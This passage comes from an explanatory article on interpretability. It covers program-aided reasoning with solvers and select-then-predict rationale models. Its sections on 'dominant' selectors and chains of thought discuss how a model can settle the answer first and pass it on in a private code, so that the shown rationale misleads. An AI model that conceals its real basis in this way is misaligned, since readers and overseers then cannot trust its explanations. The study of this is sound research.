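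The second line includes the question x again, so the guarantee no longer applies to those answers. How much this matters depends on how often the fallback is used. Without repair, Logic-LM with GPT-4 answered 43.0 per cent of the law-school puzzles correctly. The programs that ran were right 60.0 per cent of the time and account for about 19.6 of those 43 percentage points, so more than half of the correct answers must have come from ordinary reasoning. On three sets of mostly synthetic puzzles, at least 99 per cent of GPT-4's programs ran, and the fallback made almost no difference.

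A system with a fallback can keep its guarantee for answers that came from a program if it labels them for users. It can also return no answer when the program fails. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) can also withhold answers from some programs that run but can't be right, because its solver detects when the conditions contradict each other or allow more than one solution. A Python interpreter normally reports only crashes.

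### Stating the conditions or spelling out the search

SatLM can detect these problems because its programs are *declarative*. As Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, explain the term, a declarative program states what a solution is and leaves the solver to find one. An *imperative* program states how to find it. They use a small seating puzzle: Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, Ann sits to the left of Bob, and Cy is not in chair 1. A declarative version for Z3 could look like this:

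```python
from z3 import *
ann, bob, cy = Ints("ann bob cy")
s = Solver()
for chair in (ann, bob, cy):
    s.add(chair >= 1, chair <= 3)
s.add(Distinct(ann, bob, cy))   # no two people share a chair
s.add(ann < bob)                # Ann is left of Bob
s.add(cy != 1)                  # Cy is not in chair 1
s.check()
print(s.model())
```

Apart from the setting-up, each line states a condition from the puzzle. The order of the conditions makes no difference to which seatings are allowed, and no line describes how to look for one. An imperative version in plain Python spells out the search:

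```python
from itertools import permutations
for ann, bob, cy in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
    if ann < bob and cy != 1:
        print(ann, bob, cy)
        break
```

This program tries the six possible seatings one at a time and stops at the first that fits, which puts Ann in chair 1, Bob in 2 and Cy in 3. That works for three people, but twenty people have more than two quintillion possible seatings, so a programmer would have to write a cleverer search in an imperative program but only add names and conditions to a declarative one.

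The puzzle as worded has another solution, with Bob in chair 3 and Cy in 2. The imperative program stops before it gets there and prints its first find without any warning. Ye and colleagues use a stricter test for an answer:

Φ ⊨ Q = a

Here Φ is the set of conditions, Q is the quantity the question asks about, and a is the answer. The formula means that Q has the value a in every arrangement that satisfies Φ. If the question is where Ann sits, the answer "chair 1" passes, because she sits there in both seatings. No answer passes for where Bob sits, so the system can report that the puzzle is ambiguous.

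Ye and colleagues divide reasoning into parsing the question, planning how to solve it and executing the plan. In an imperative system, the language model does both the parsing and the planning. They point out that much of Faithful Chain-of-Thought works this way, including the family puzzles, where the translator chooses which relations to link and in what order. The kitchen robot is an exception, because a separate planner does the planning. In a declarative system, the model only parses. Given that two numbers add up to 3 and differ by 1, it can simply write x + y = 3 and x − y = 1. An imperative program would need a line such as `x = (3 + 1) / 2`, which the model has to work out and can get wrong.

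An imperative program shows the reader the steps that led to the answer. A declarative program stays closer to the wording of the question, which makes it easier to check, but the solver carries out the steps internally. Ye and colleagues note that their solvers can also output a proof, so a reader can still see the steps by reading the proof.

Models don't necessarily write declarative programs by default. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that a model asked for Python or Prolog tended to write imperative code, even though Prolog is a declarative language. The researchers got declarative programs by putting an example of one in the prompt.

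### How recent systems work

The models used as translators in 2022 wrote the program straight away. Amonkar and colleagues note that today's translators are often reasoning models, which first write a reasoning trace. In their tests, the average trace was about 26,600 tokens (words or parts of words) for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about 1,900 for GPT-OSS-120B. The solver never receives the trace, but the model can use it while writing the program and might already have worked out the answer there. One precaution is to replace the names and numbers in a question with placeholders such as "Person1" and supply the real values only when the program runs, so that the model can't write a finished answer into the program.

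Some systems have the model write one program for a whole family of problems, and the program takes each case as data. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, tested this on 4,577 cases of 100 kinds of problem, such as scheduling bus drivers. They compared plain Python, Python with the constraint solver OR-Tools, and MiniZinc, a declarative language. All three language models they tested produced the most correct solutions with Python and OR-Tools. Since they had connected MiniZinc to the same solver, they attributed the difference between these two to how familiar the models were with each way of writing the problem.

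Repair has also become more systematic. Wang and colleagues first run each program on a small case to see whether it works at all, then on a harder one with a time limit. They allow up to four rounds of correction, but neither check tests whether the solution is right. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) includes a version in which the model edits its program to add a constraint rather than to fix errors, after first writing a Z3 program for the basic planning task.

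Wang and colleagues also had to use the prompt to forbid models from adding their own fallback. Otherwise, models wrote programs that called OR-Tools but passed hard cases to a custom Python search. Unlike Logic-LM's fallback, this one is part of the program, so the program still determines the answer. But a reader could wrongly assume that the answer came from OR-Tools.

#### Choosing a solver for each question

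Logic-LM has several solvers, but its designers decided in advance which one to use for each set of problems. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) leaves this decision to a language model. The model splits the input into separate problems and labels each with the type of reasoning it needs. A router then assigns each problem to the solver for that type: Pyke, Prover9, Z3 or MiniZinc. Language models translate the problem into that solver's language and, after the solver has run, word the final answer.

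Choosing the solver was easier than translating the question. On a mixture of five datasets, one of them about matching patients to clinical trials, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the expected solver at least 98 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so slightly more often than GPT-4o but got fewer answers right, mainly because its translations were worse. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 76.8 per cent of the time, and few of its translations led to a right answer until the researchers trained it on examples from GPT-4o.

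*Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) adds a choice, for each question, between writing a program and using ordinary chain-of-thought, because some questions, such as those about someone's emotions, give a program little to compute. If the system chooses a program, a language model first extracts the relevant facts from the question as structured data, then writes code that takes the data as input. For the pear question, the data would hold the two densities and the code would compare them. This makes it easier for a reader to check the facts separately from the reasoning, although both still come from the model.

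The system then checks the code for syntax errors, unfinished parts, results of the wrong type and hard-coded answers. If it finds any, it has the model write a new version. If no version passes within the set number of attempts, the system runs the last one anyway.

To decide whether to write a program, the model scores the question on ten criteria, such as how easy it would be to formalise. In one version, a simple statistical classifier makes the decision from these scores alone, so the decision is itself faithful by construction. A user could see which scores led to the decision, but not why the model gave those scores.

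## What the design guarantees, stated exactly

Both designs have the form r = f(x), y = g(r). Their guarantee follows from the second equation by a short argument:

1. The second stage receives r and nothing else.
2. The input can therefore affect the answer only by affecting r.
3. If two inputs x₁ and x₂ give the same intermediate, so that f(x₁) = f(x₂), then g(f(x₁)) = g(f(x₂)), and they get the same answer.

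If the second stage involves chance, the same holds for probabilities: p(y | x, r) = p(y | r). Given r, the rest of the input does not change the probability of any answer. The argument assumes nothing about how f and g work, which is why Jain and colleagues can promise faithful rationales "even if the classifier is arbitrarily complex".

The argument requires r to include everything the second stage receives, which can be more than a reader sees. When the software replaces hidden words with zeros, the predictor also receives the positions of the kept words. If the selector keeps only "beautiful" from two reviews, the intermediates differ if the word comes third in one review and tenth in the other. With the partial-strength masks of Bastings and colleagues, r includes the strength of each word. In the reading-comprehension task that Jain and colleagues used, the predictor receives the question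 as well as the selected words, so the guarantee covers only the passage.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) reports that researchers accept highlighted words as a faithful explanation if those words were "provably the only input to the predictor".

### Unselected words can still change the answer

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls the main benefit of the select-then-predict design "certification of exclusion", meaning that "any unselected input is guaranteed to have no contribution to prediction". *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim in nearly the same words. Highlighting by attention weights gives no such guarantee, since a word with a low weight can still affect the prediction a great deal. Whether the claim about select-then-predict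 is true depends on what "contribution" means.

A hypothetical system labels one-line film reviews as positive or negative. Its selector keeps only the word of praise if the film is French and only the word of criticism if it is not. Its predictor outputs "positive" for "clever" and "negative" for "slow".

| | Input | Kept word | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | French film, clever but slow | clever | positive |
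| B | German film, clever but slow | slow | negative |
| C | French film, clever but long | clever | positive |
| D | German film, witty but slow | slow | negative |

A and C have the same rationale, so they must get the same answer, and the difference between "slow" and "long" has no effect. The same goes for B and D. But A and B get opposite answers even though they differ only in the film's nationality, which the selector never keeps. A reader who sees that B is negative because of "slow" could not tell that the review would have been positive if the film had been French.

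The theory of causation has terms for this. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes the *total effect* of a change, which is what happens to the outcome when everything downstream is free to respond, from the *controlled direct effect*, which is what happens when the variables in between stay fixed. Write 1 for a positive answer and 0 for a negative one, and change "French" to "German" in review A:

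total effect = Y(German) − Y(French) = 0 − 1 = −1

direct effect with r fixed at "clever" = Y(German, clever) − Y(French, clever) = 1 − 1 = 0

direct effect with r fixed at "slow" = Y(German, slow) − Y(French, slow) = 0 − 0 = 0

We fix r by giving the predictor the same word regardless of what the selector would have chosen. The direct effect is then zero for every possible rationale, as it would be for any unselected word in any system of this form. The total effect can still be as large as the scale allows, because it includes the word's influence on what the selector chooses. Certifying that an excluded word has no effect is therefore correct for direct effects but false for total effects.

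Pearl's hiring example shows why the difference matters. In a discrimination case, the employer has to show that an applicant's sex did not directly influence the decision, even if it had an influence through qualifications. If the law forbids the hiring agent to ask about sex, and nothing else reveals it, any remaining preference must be indirect. The predictor in a select-then-predict system is like a hiring agent who doesn't know the applicant's sex but works from a file prepared by a colleague who does. Jain and colleagues give gender as an example of a sensitive feature that a model might use unnoticed if its explanations are not faithful. If a rationale contains no gendered words, the predictor did not read any, but the selector read any that were in the full input and may have used them to choose the rationale.

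Selections in real systems depend on small details elsewhere in the text. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021), Zheng, Booth and colleagues trained the 2016 system and that of Bastings and colleagues on film-review sentences, then replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Among replacements that left the predicted label unchanged, the selection changed in 22.6 per cent of cases for the 2016 system and 33.5 per cent for the newer one. In the newer system, over 70 per cent of the changes happened at words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away. Graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give about 40.

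This experiment shows that the step from input to rationale is sensitive and that people can't predict it. The choice of replacements limits the experiment to that step, so it doesn't show how often the resulting changes in the rationale alter the answer.

The certificate shows which words the predictor did not receive, but it does not show that the predictor used every word it did receive. If the rationale is "beautiful clear dark gold", the predictor may have relied on "beautiful" and ignored the rest. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the same gap in a different kind of system, in which one module describes a model's internal state in words and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description. One example description contains a list of apologetic words that trigger the state, such as "sorry", followed by the claim that the model is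 choosing to break bad news gently. That claim might not help the reconstruction, in which case the description would pass the reconstruction test equally well whether or not the claim was true.

Jacovi and Goldberg list six things that a reader could reasonably take a highlight to mean, including that the marked text contains all the information behind the decision, that the system marked it before deciding, and that it is enough for making the decision. They argue that select-then-predict systems guarantee none of the six. In their view, the marked text may not be enough for making the decision even though the predictor gets its answer from it, because the selector may already have made the decision.

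### Any black box can meet the guarantee

Take any model h that maps inputs to answers, however opaque. There are two easy ways to turn it into a two-stage system.

**The intermediate is the whole input.** Let f copy x unchanged, and let g be the black box h. The second stage receives only r, as required, and two inputs with the same r get the same answer because they are the same input. The explanation of a review's label is then the full review. This can happen in practice. The jointly trained systems that Jain and colleagues tested tended towards selecting everything or nothing, so the researchers had to cut the rationales to a fixed length before passing them on to make a fair comparison.

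**The intermediate can be the answer itself.** Suppose f is the black box h, and g copies what it receives. The intermediate r is then the word "positive", or a program that consists of `print(42)`. The answer still depends on the input only through r, as the design guarantees, but the explanation only restates the answer. A selector can't output "positive" if the review doesn't contain the word, but it can pick other words that stand for it in a private code.

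Zheng and colleagues point out that ordinary neural networks fit the pattern too. A typical image classifier condenses the picture into a vector of numbers, and its last layer computes the label from that vector. The vector fully meets the definition of an intermediate, and similar images tend to have similar vectors. Yet hardly anyone offers the vector as an explanation, because nobody understands the network that produced it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale should not count as an explanation by default just because it is made of words.

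The guarantee is useful only if the rationale r is limited and people understand what the second stage does with it. A cap on length rules out copying the whole input, but it doesn't stop the first stage from passing on the answer, which is usually shorter than any sensible explanation. A very tight cap may even encourage this. Requiring the rationale to consist of words from the input helps, but the first stage can still encode the answer in its choice of words.

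In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) train a model to write a chain of thought of limited length, then answer from that text without seeing the question. Training raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 19.6 to 57.1 per cent. Across tasks it came within about 3 to 4 points of a comparison model without the restriction. To discourage the model from writing in a private code, they penalised it for drifting from its original way of writing, and they found that other language models could also use the texts. This is good experimental evidence that the texts contain ordinary reasoning, but the two-stage design does not guarantee it, because a model could follow the same design while writing in code.

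One can also restrict the second stage. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) describes a system that converts an input into scores for a set of concepts, selects a few of them and predicts from those. A second, hostile selector looks for concepts that would make the predictor give a wrong answer. The predictor may decline to answer, and the system passes if the honest selector usually leads it to the right answer and the hostile one rarely leads it to a wrong one. The film-review system would fail this test, because if review A is really positive, a hostile selector can get a wrong answer just by selecting "slow". The test therefore limits how far the selection can steer the answer, but *Neural Concept Verifier* says this is "explicitly not a causal guarantee", since it does not show that the concepts are causally sufficient for the task.

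### A predictor and a solver compared

The two designs differ most in how well people understand the second stage. The predictor that turns "clever" into "positive" is a neural network, which we can study as we would any black box, by trying other rationales and recording the results.

A solver's rules are public, so anyone who knows Python can explain each step from `2 * 12 + 3 * 6` to 42. Readers of the program can therefore see how the answer is derived, while a rationale shows them only the text that the answer is based on. This is the strongest reason to prefer programs for questions that can be written as code.

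A program's text does not always fully explain its answer. The declarative program for the seating puzzle has two solutions and prints whichever the solver finds first. The program's conditions explain why that seating is allowed, but a reader would have to follow the solver's search to see why it was printed instead of the other.

### Comments, translation and names

The program design guarantees only that the executed code produced the answer. It does not cover the English comments, and in the main experiments of Lyu and colleagues nothing forces comments and code to agree. In the ticket problem, the translator could have written this:

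```python
# 2. What does one child pay? (support: ["children pay half"])
child_price = adult_price / 3
```

The comment correctly reflects the question but misdescribes the code. Python ignores the comment, uses a price of 4 euros per child and returns 36. A user who reads only the English, as people without a programming background are likely to do, would be misled about how the system got its answer.

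With the program fixed, comments have no direct effect on the answer, but they can affect it indirectly because the language model generates each line of code with the comments above it as input. Lyu and colleagues removed comments from the worked examples in the prompt and measured accuracy. It hardly changed on mathematics, dates and robot planning, but fell clearly on the family puzzles. There, one introductory line, which said that a program would follow to answer the sub-questions, made a difference of 31.3 points by itself.

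The larger gap is in the translation stage. Lyu and colleagues concede that this stage is "still opaque" and say they do not claim to make it interpretable. A reader of the ticket program can see that a child's ticket costs half of 12, but not what led the model to write that line. It may have come from the phrase "children pay half", as the comment indicates, or from a tendency to halve children's prices that the model learned in training. Both would produce the same program, so a reader can't determine from the program which it was.

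A full explanation of the whole system may be impossible. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that four things cannot all hold: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful to its behaviour. The proof does not establish how close to complete faithfulness an explanation can come. Two-stage systems can be read as a compromise, since they explain the second stage exactly but leave out the first.

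Names cause a subtler problem because the solver doesn't interpret them. A Datalog engine treats `Has_density("pear", 0.6)` as a label followed by two values, and it would reach the same result if the label were `Has_price` throughout the program. The solver's rules define `>`, but only the translator's choice of name connects the fact to the density of pears.

The problem is worse when the operations themselves are neural networks. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, studied *neural module networks*, which answer questions by running a program whose functions are small trained networks. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

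```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

Judging by the names of its steps, the program finds the dogs in a picture, picks out the black ones and checks whether the two counts are equal. But the training rewards only correct final answers, so the `find` step doesn't have to find anything.

The researchers had experts mark the correct output of each module for 536 examples, then scored the modules' outputs against these. They supplied the programs, so any errors came from the modules. The basic system judged 71.2 per cent of sentences correctly, about as well as a comparable network with no modules (71.7 per cent). But its modules scored only 0.11 on F1, where the highest possible score was 0.89. In the dog example, `find[dogs]` missed a dog that wasn't black, because `find` was already doing part of the filtering. In another case, `count` returned the correct number,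 three, although the output of `find` was mostly meaningless. This `count` module had access to the image features, so it could perform the other modules' tasks.

Three changes raised the score to 0.47, with accuracy at 68.7 per cent: simpler counting, extra training for `find` and `filter` on labelled pictures, and hiding the rest of the sentence from each module. The modules' behaviour was then closer to what their names describe, but still far from matching it.

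Subramanian and colleagues call the basic system's programs unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg, discussing the same finding, hold that the program reports the chain of computation accurately but the modules don't do what their names lead people to expect. The disagreement is about whether the names are part of the explanation. It makes more sense to include them, since a reader learns almost nothing from the program without them, and the explanation is then unfaithful wherever a name is wrong.

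*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found a related weakness in networks that classify graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. Some of these networks compare the input with learned typical examples, called prototypes, and compute the answer from the comparison. Their explanations are faithful by construction to the prototypes. However, to show users which parts of the graph mattered, the system must translate the prototypes back into pieces of the input. That translation is usually inexact, so the guarantee does not extend to the explanation users see. The measured faithfulness of these final explanations varied so much between datasets that the researchers found it hard to call the networks faithful by design.

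Results like these support the warning in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* against taking the phrase "inherently interpretable" at face value. The paper recommends giving such models the same faithfulness tests as post-hoc explanations. It cites attention weights, which researchers treated as inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on them. For a two-stage system, the code shows that the second stage received only r, but everything else a reader is likely to infer needs testing, such as that `find` does what its name suggests or that an unselected word made no difference.

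### Faithful answers can be wrong

Faithfulness does not make an answer correct, as the Yootó example showed. A program with a false step can also return the right answer. Lyu and colleagues asked crowd workers to check programs that had produced correct answers. On most kinds of problem, the workers judged over 90 per cent of the programs fully correct, but on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for general knowledge, they judged only 66.7 per cent fully correct. Some of their complaints were mistaken, but faulty reasoning often produces the right answer when there are only two to choose from. Asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the system correctly answered yes, but its reasoning stated that Pakistan consists of Pakistan, Afghanistan and India.

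For people who fix these systems, explanations of wrong answers are at least as useful as explanations of right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a highlight can help a developer tell whether the system picked the wrong part of the text or picked the right part and drew the wrong conclusion. Similarly, a program that returns a wrong answer must contain a wrong fact, a wrong step or a misreading of the question, unless the solver has a bug.

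## When the selector has already decided

Because the selector in a select-then-predict system reads the whole text, it may work out the answer first, then pick words that will lead the predictor to the same answer. The selector would then have made the real decision, with no explanation of how it did so. Some descriptions of the design rule this out. Brinner and Zarrieß, for example, write that predicting from the rationale alone ensures "that the selected words were responsible for the classification".

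### A review of a film about Iran

Jacovi and Goldberg call such a selector *dominant*. Their example is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The system wrongly labels it negative and gives "disappointed" as the rationale. A reader would probably conclude that the system gave that word too much weight.

In the example, the cause is different. The word "Iran" went with negative reviews more reliably than "disappointed" did, since people also write "not disappointed". The selector settled on "negative" because of "Iran", and changing that word to "Hawaii" would make the label positive. It passed on "disappointed" because its training also taught it to imitate human annotators, who tend to avoid giving a film's country as a reason for disliking it. (A selector "decides" only in the sense that its internal computation has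 already settled the label.)

The predictor's accuracy does not reveal any of this. Suppose 1,000 training reviews contain "disappointed" and 600 of them are negative. Suppose also that the selector passes the word on only when other clues, such as "Iran", point to a negative label, and that these clues are right 90 per cent of the time. Then

P(negative | the review contains "disappointed") = 0.6

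P(negative | the selector chose "disappointed") = 0.9

The predictor receives only the chosen words, so it learns the second probability. It does equally well on new reviews because the same selector chooses the words from those too. Liu and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that researchers have long confused the two probabilities by treating pairs of rationales and labels as a sample of the data, when they are a sample of what one particular selector picks from it. Detecting the influence of "Iran" requires changing the word in the full review and rerunning both the selector and the predictor, which measures the word's total effect.

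Zheng and colleagues show how to deliberately build a convincing system of this kind. An ordinary classifier first labels the full review. A rule then keeps the three most positive words if the label is positive, or the three most negative if it is negative. A predictor learns to recover the label from those three words, and a single network learns to imitate both the classifier and the rule. The resulting system has one selector and one predictor, like any other, and its rationales are sensible opinion words, but every label comes from the original black-box classifier.

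Both cases are invented, and neither shows how often trained selectors behave this way. A selector also needs some incentive to leave out the clue it used. In the Iran example, human annotations provided that incentive. Many systems don't use such annotations, but nearly all limit the length of the rationale, which can also be an incentive.

### Features that only steer the selection

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that a length penalty can give a selector enough incentive to omit features that affect the label. They define a *control-flow feature* as one that only determines which other features matter. Lemma 2 applies to data in which the label depends on the input through a decision tree, with a different set of features at the end of each branch. If the selector and predictor train jointly, and the penalty rises with the number of selected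 features, the best solution leaves out the control-flow features.

In one of their test cases, the input is eleven random numbers, x₁ to x₁₁, and the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + f), where

f = exp(x₁x₂) if x₁₁ < 0

f = exp(x₃² + x₄² + x₅² + x₆² − 4) if x₁₁ ≥ 0

When x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and x₃ to x₆ are all 0.5, the probability of label 1 is about 0.12 if x₁₁ is negative and about 0.95 otherwise. The label depends mostly on the sign of x₁₁, but the selector doesn't need to include x₁₁. It can select x₁ and x₂ when x₁₁ is negative and x₃ to x₆ when it is not, and the predictor can infer which formula applies from which features it receives. Adding x₁₁ would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. The general proof uses the same reasoning, and it requires each branch to end in a different set of features because otherwise the predictor could not infer the branch.

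Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death among patients with chest pain. If a patient's blood level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to the risk. If it is normal, the pain may have another source, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A system could select the heart images for one patient and the X-ray for another without ever selecting troponin. A doctor who read these rationales would not learn that the troponin level had determined which image the system selected.

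The lemma describes the best possible solution, which real training only approaches. On three datasets like the one above, three jointly trained methods selected x₁₁ in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training and, for one method, to a fixed selection size that let it include x₁₁ without penalty.

Their own method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections instead of the selector's choices. This predictor receives x₁ and x₂ equally often in both branches, so it needs x₁₁ to determine how they relate to the label. REAL-X selected x₁₁ every time, and its accuracy was within 1.2 points of the best joint method's. On the dataset above, 10.7 per cent of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3 per cent for two of the joint methods and 22 per cent for the third.

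The same training would help with the Iran review. A predictor that had learned from random selections would treat "disappointed" as the weak clue it is, and the selector would do better by including "Iran" too. But in a review that calls a film "clever but slow", both words are real evidence, and a REAL-X selector could still decide on a label first and include only the word that favours it.

### Summary or evidence

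Jacovi and Goldberg draw on social psychology to explain why dominant selectors mislead people. An explanation of someone's behaviour, such as "she drank the water because she was thirsty", gives a chain of causes, but listeners also infer an intention from it. People do this even with things that have no intentions. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants attributed emotions and purposes to animated geometric shapes.

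With highlighted words, there are two natural readings. A reader may take them as a summary, made before the decision so that the decision could rest on it, or as evidence, picked out afterwards to support a decision already made. The six assumptions that, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, the design does not guarantee each belong to one of these readings or to both:

| What a reader may assume about the marked text | Reading | Why the design does not guarantee it |
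|---|---|---|
| It supports the decision | Evidence | If selection comes first, there is no decision yet to support |
| The system chose it after deciding | Evidence | The design officially puts selection first |
| It is enough for making the decision | Both | The predictor's success may depend on a decision the selector has already made |
| The system chose it without regard to the decision | Summary | The selector may have aimed at a particular answer |
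| The system chose it before deciding | Summary | The selector may have decided first |
| It includes all the information behind the decision | Summary | "Iran" was behind the decision and is missing |

When a select-then-predict system works as advertised, its rationales come close to being summaries of the input. But the selector can also predict the answer first and then choose text to convey it to the predictor, without any visible change in the rationales. A particular selector may only summarise, but readers can't tell this from its rationales. It is also possible that the pattern of marks alone gives away the answer, or that the marked text explains nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect readers to assume either, but the design permits both.

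They illustrate the practical stakes with a long, mixed review of a plastic book holder. Two imaginary systems label it positive. One highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights a longer selection that works as a summary. "Nice" is short and sufficient for the prediction, which is what Lei and colleagues required of a rationale in 2016, assuming that a short selection is interpretable. But a selector that picks one word of praise from a review full of complaints has already weighed the praise against the complaints. If someone claims that the product's sturdiness did not affect the label, we can't check that from the word "nice". The longer selection seems more useful for checking it, provided that its selector was summarising the review.

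### Deciding first and checking afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg propose to make the hidden decision official. In *predict-select-verify*, the model m labels the full text x, and a selector then looks for a mask h that leaves the label unchanged:

ŷ = m(x)

choose h such that m(h ⊙ x) = ŷ

The symbol ⊙ means the mask hides the unselected words. In the second line, the system checks that the model gives the same label when run on the selected words alone. This check guarantees everything in the table that belongs to the evidence reading. The selector can't determine the answer, since the answer comes first, and accuracy doesn't drop, since the model has the full text.

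In exchange, the system no longer explains how it reached the answer. The model could label the Iran review negative because of "Iran", and "disappointed" would pass the check as long as the model also considers that word negative by itself. Jacovi and Goldberg still call these highlights faithful by construction, because the system does follow its stated procedure. But it no longer computes the answer from the rationale, and its full-text decision is as opaque as any other classifier's. The reader gets an after-the-fact explanation with one useful, tested property, which is that the highlight alone leads the model to the same label.

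Many selections can pass the same test, including "nice" for the book holder. To get more informative ones, Jacovi and Goldberg have the system explain why the model predicted one label rather than another. The user names the other label and marks words that seem to support it. If the model predicts that label from those words alone, the system searches for the smallest addition that restores the original one.

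The search can also run automatically. In one example, a model wrongly filed a business story about faulty Siemens phones under science and technology. When the headline was removed, the model filed the story correctly. Restoring any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" brought the error back. This shows a developer which words can cause the error, but not how the model weighs them.

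Zheng and colleagues object that this procedure runs the model on texts with words missing, which may differ so much from its training data that its answers are arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly guarded against this by including randomly masked texts in training.

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove that finding the smallest selection that preserves a network's label is NP-complete, even when the hidden features all take fixed values, so exact search is impractical for long texts. They instead train a network to output a label and a selection together. During training, the network processes each input again with only the selection intact, and the training loss penalizes changes to the label and larger selections.

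On film reviews, the network selected 29 per cent of the words on average. When a blank marker replaced the other words, its label stayed the same in 98 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell by about 0.9 points. When random words replaced them instead, the network needed about half the text, and the label stayed the same in 96 per cent of cases. The selections are not always what a person would call reasons. For one negative review, they included "Don't" but also "found this" and "off".

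### A selector that does not know the task

Jacovi and Goldberg also consider the opposite remedy, a selector that summarises the text and is trained without any information about the predictor's task. Its selection couldn't be made to favour a particular answer, so it would be correct to read it as a summary. They say that this is hard to achieve and that no current model does it. FRESH, for example, trains its selector and predictor separately, but it selects text using scores from a classifier trained on the labels.

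A general summary may also omit what the task needs. To judge whether a verb agrees with its subject, a system needs both words, and a summary of the sentence's content may drop either. A summariser can bias the prediction even if it isn't given the task. If it regularly left out complaints, it would tilt reviews towards "positive", whatever its designers intended.

### Scoring every sentence separately

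Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, remove the separate selector. They split a document into sentences, and one BERT model scores every label using each sentence alone. The highest label score for a sentence is the model's confidence. The sentence with the highest confidence becomes the rationale, and its top label becomes the answer.

The training data don't need to show which sentence is best. For sentence i, let lᵢ be the prediction error and cᵢ the confidence. Training minimises

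Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

The weights wᵢ add up to 1, so the model can't give every sentence zero weight. It can lower the total only by raising its confidence in sentences that lead to the right label and lowering it for the rest. The constant τ controls how quickly training concentrates on a single sentence.

Each sentence's score is independent of the others, so an unselected sentence can change the answer only by scoring higher than the selected one. The selector therefore cannot base the answer on one sentence and pass a different one to the predictor. Because the Iran review is a single sentence, the rationale would include the word "Iran", but it would not show whether "Iran" or "disappointed" mattered more.

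The table shows percentage accuracy on film reviews, MultiRC (reading comprehension) and FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia articles).

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on the full text | 90.2 | 67.7 | 90.1 |
| One sentence, trained on labels only | 90.1 | 66.8 | 60.6 |
| One sentence, trained on human-marked rationales too | 90.7 | 69.1 | 85.8 |

On the first two tasks, the restriction barely reduces performance. The MultiRC result is suspicious because the dataset's questions should require several sentences. Glockner and colleagues examined the selected sentences and found that the model relied heavily on words a sentence shared with the proposed answer, a shortcut they could not have seen from its high accuracy alone.

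The model did badly on film reviews because they mix praise and criticism. One negative review praises the actors for four sentences, then says that the film "ultimately fails". A sentence of praise alone doesn't reveal that the verdict is negative, and training on such sentences gives the model contradictory examples. Without human-marked rationales, it recognised 93 per cent of negative reviews but only 32 per cent of positive ones.

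The method also can't identify whom "she" refers to if the name is in an earlier sentence. Glockner and colleagues say they "essentially buy faithfulness by explicitly omitting all other information". They recommend showing the chosen sentence in its context, so readers can notice when it means something different there.

### Constraining the selector during training

Other researchers keep the selector and try to discourage hidden decisions. Some require *comprehensiveness*, which *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) defines as leaving behind no words from which anyone could infer the correct label. To enforce this, they train a second predictor to guess the label from the unselected words, and they train the selector to make that predictor fail. If the selector left "Iran" behind, the second predictor could use it, so the selector would have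 to include it.

This works less well for control-flow features. The sign of x₁₁ alone carries little information about the label, so a second predictor gains little from it. Zheng and colleagues add that a selector can pass on all the evidence along with a private cue, and the predictor can then follow the cue and ignore the evidence. The fuller rationale would also make the system look more trustworthy.

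Liu and colleagues add an adversarial selector, like the one in *Neural Concept Verifier*, that picks out misleading words. The predictor learns to treat these words as uninformative by giving each label a probability of 0.5. On the appearance aspect of beer reviews, with about 10 per cent of the text selected, this raised the F1 score for agreement with human annotation from 48.8 to 57.8.

Mixed reviews are again the hard case, because the hostile selector can pick real praise from a negative review. Liu and colleagues show that if praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the predictor will still assign it a probability of at least 0.75 of being positive. (In the worst case, the predictor receives the same praise equally often with a target of 1 and a target of 0.5, and learns the average.) This keeps the predictor accurate, but a selector can still make it label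 a mixed review positive by passing on only the praise.

### Explaining the selector with another selector

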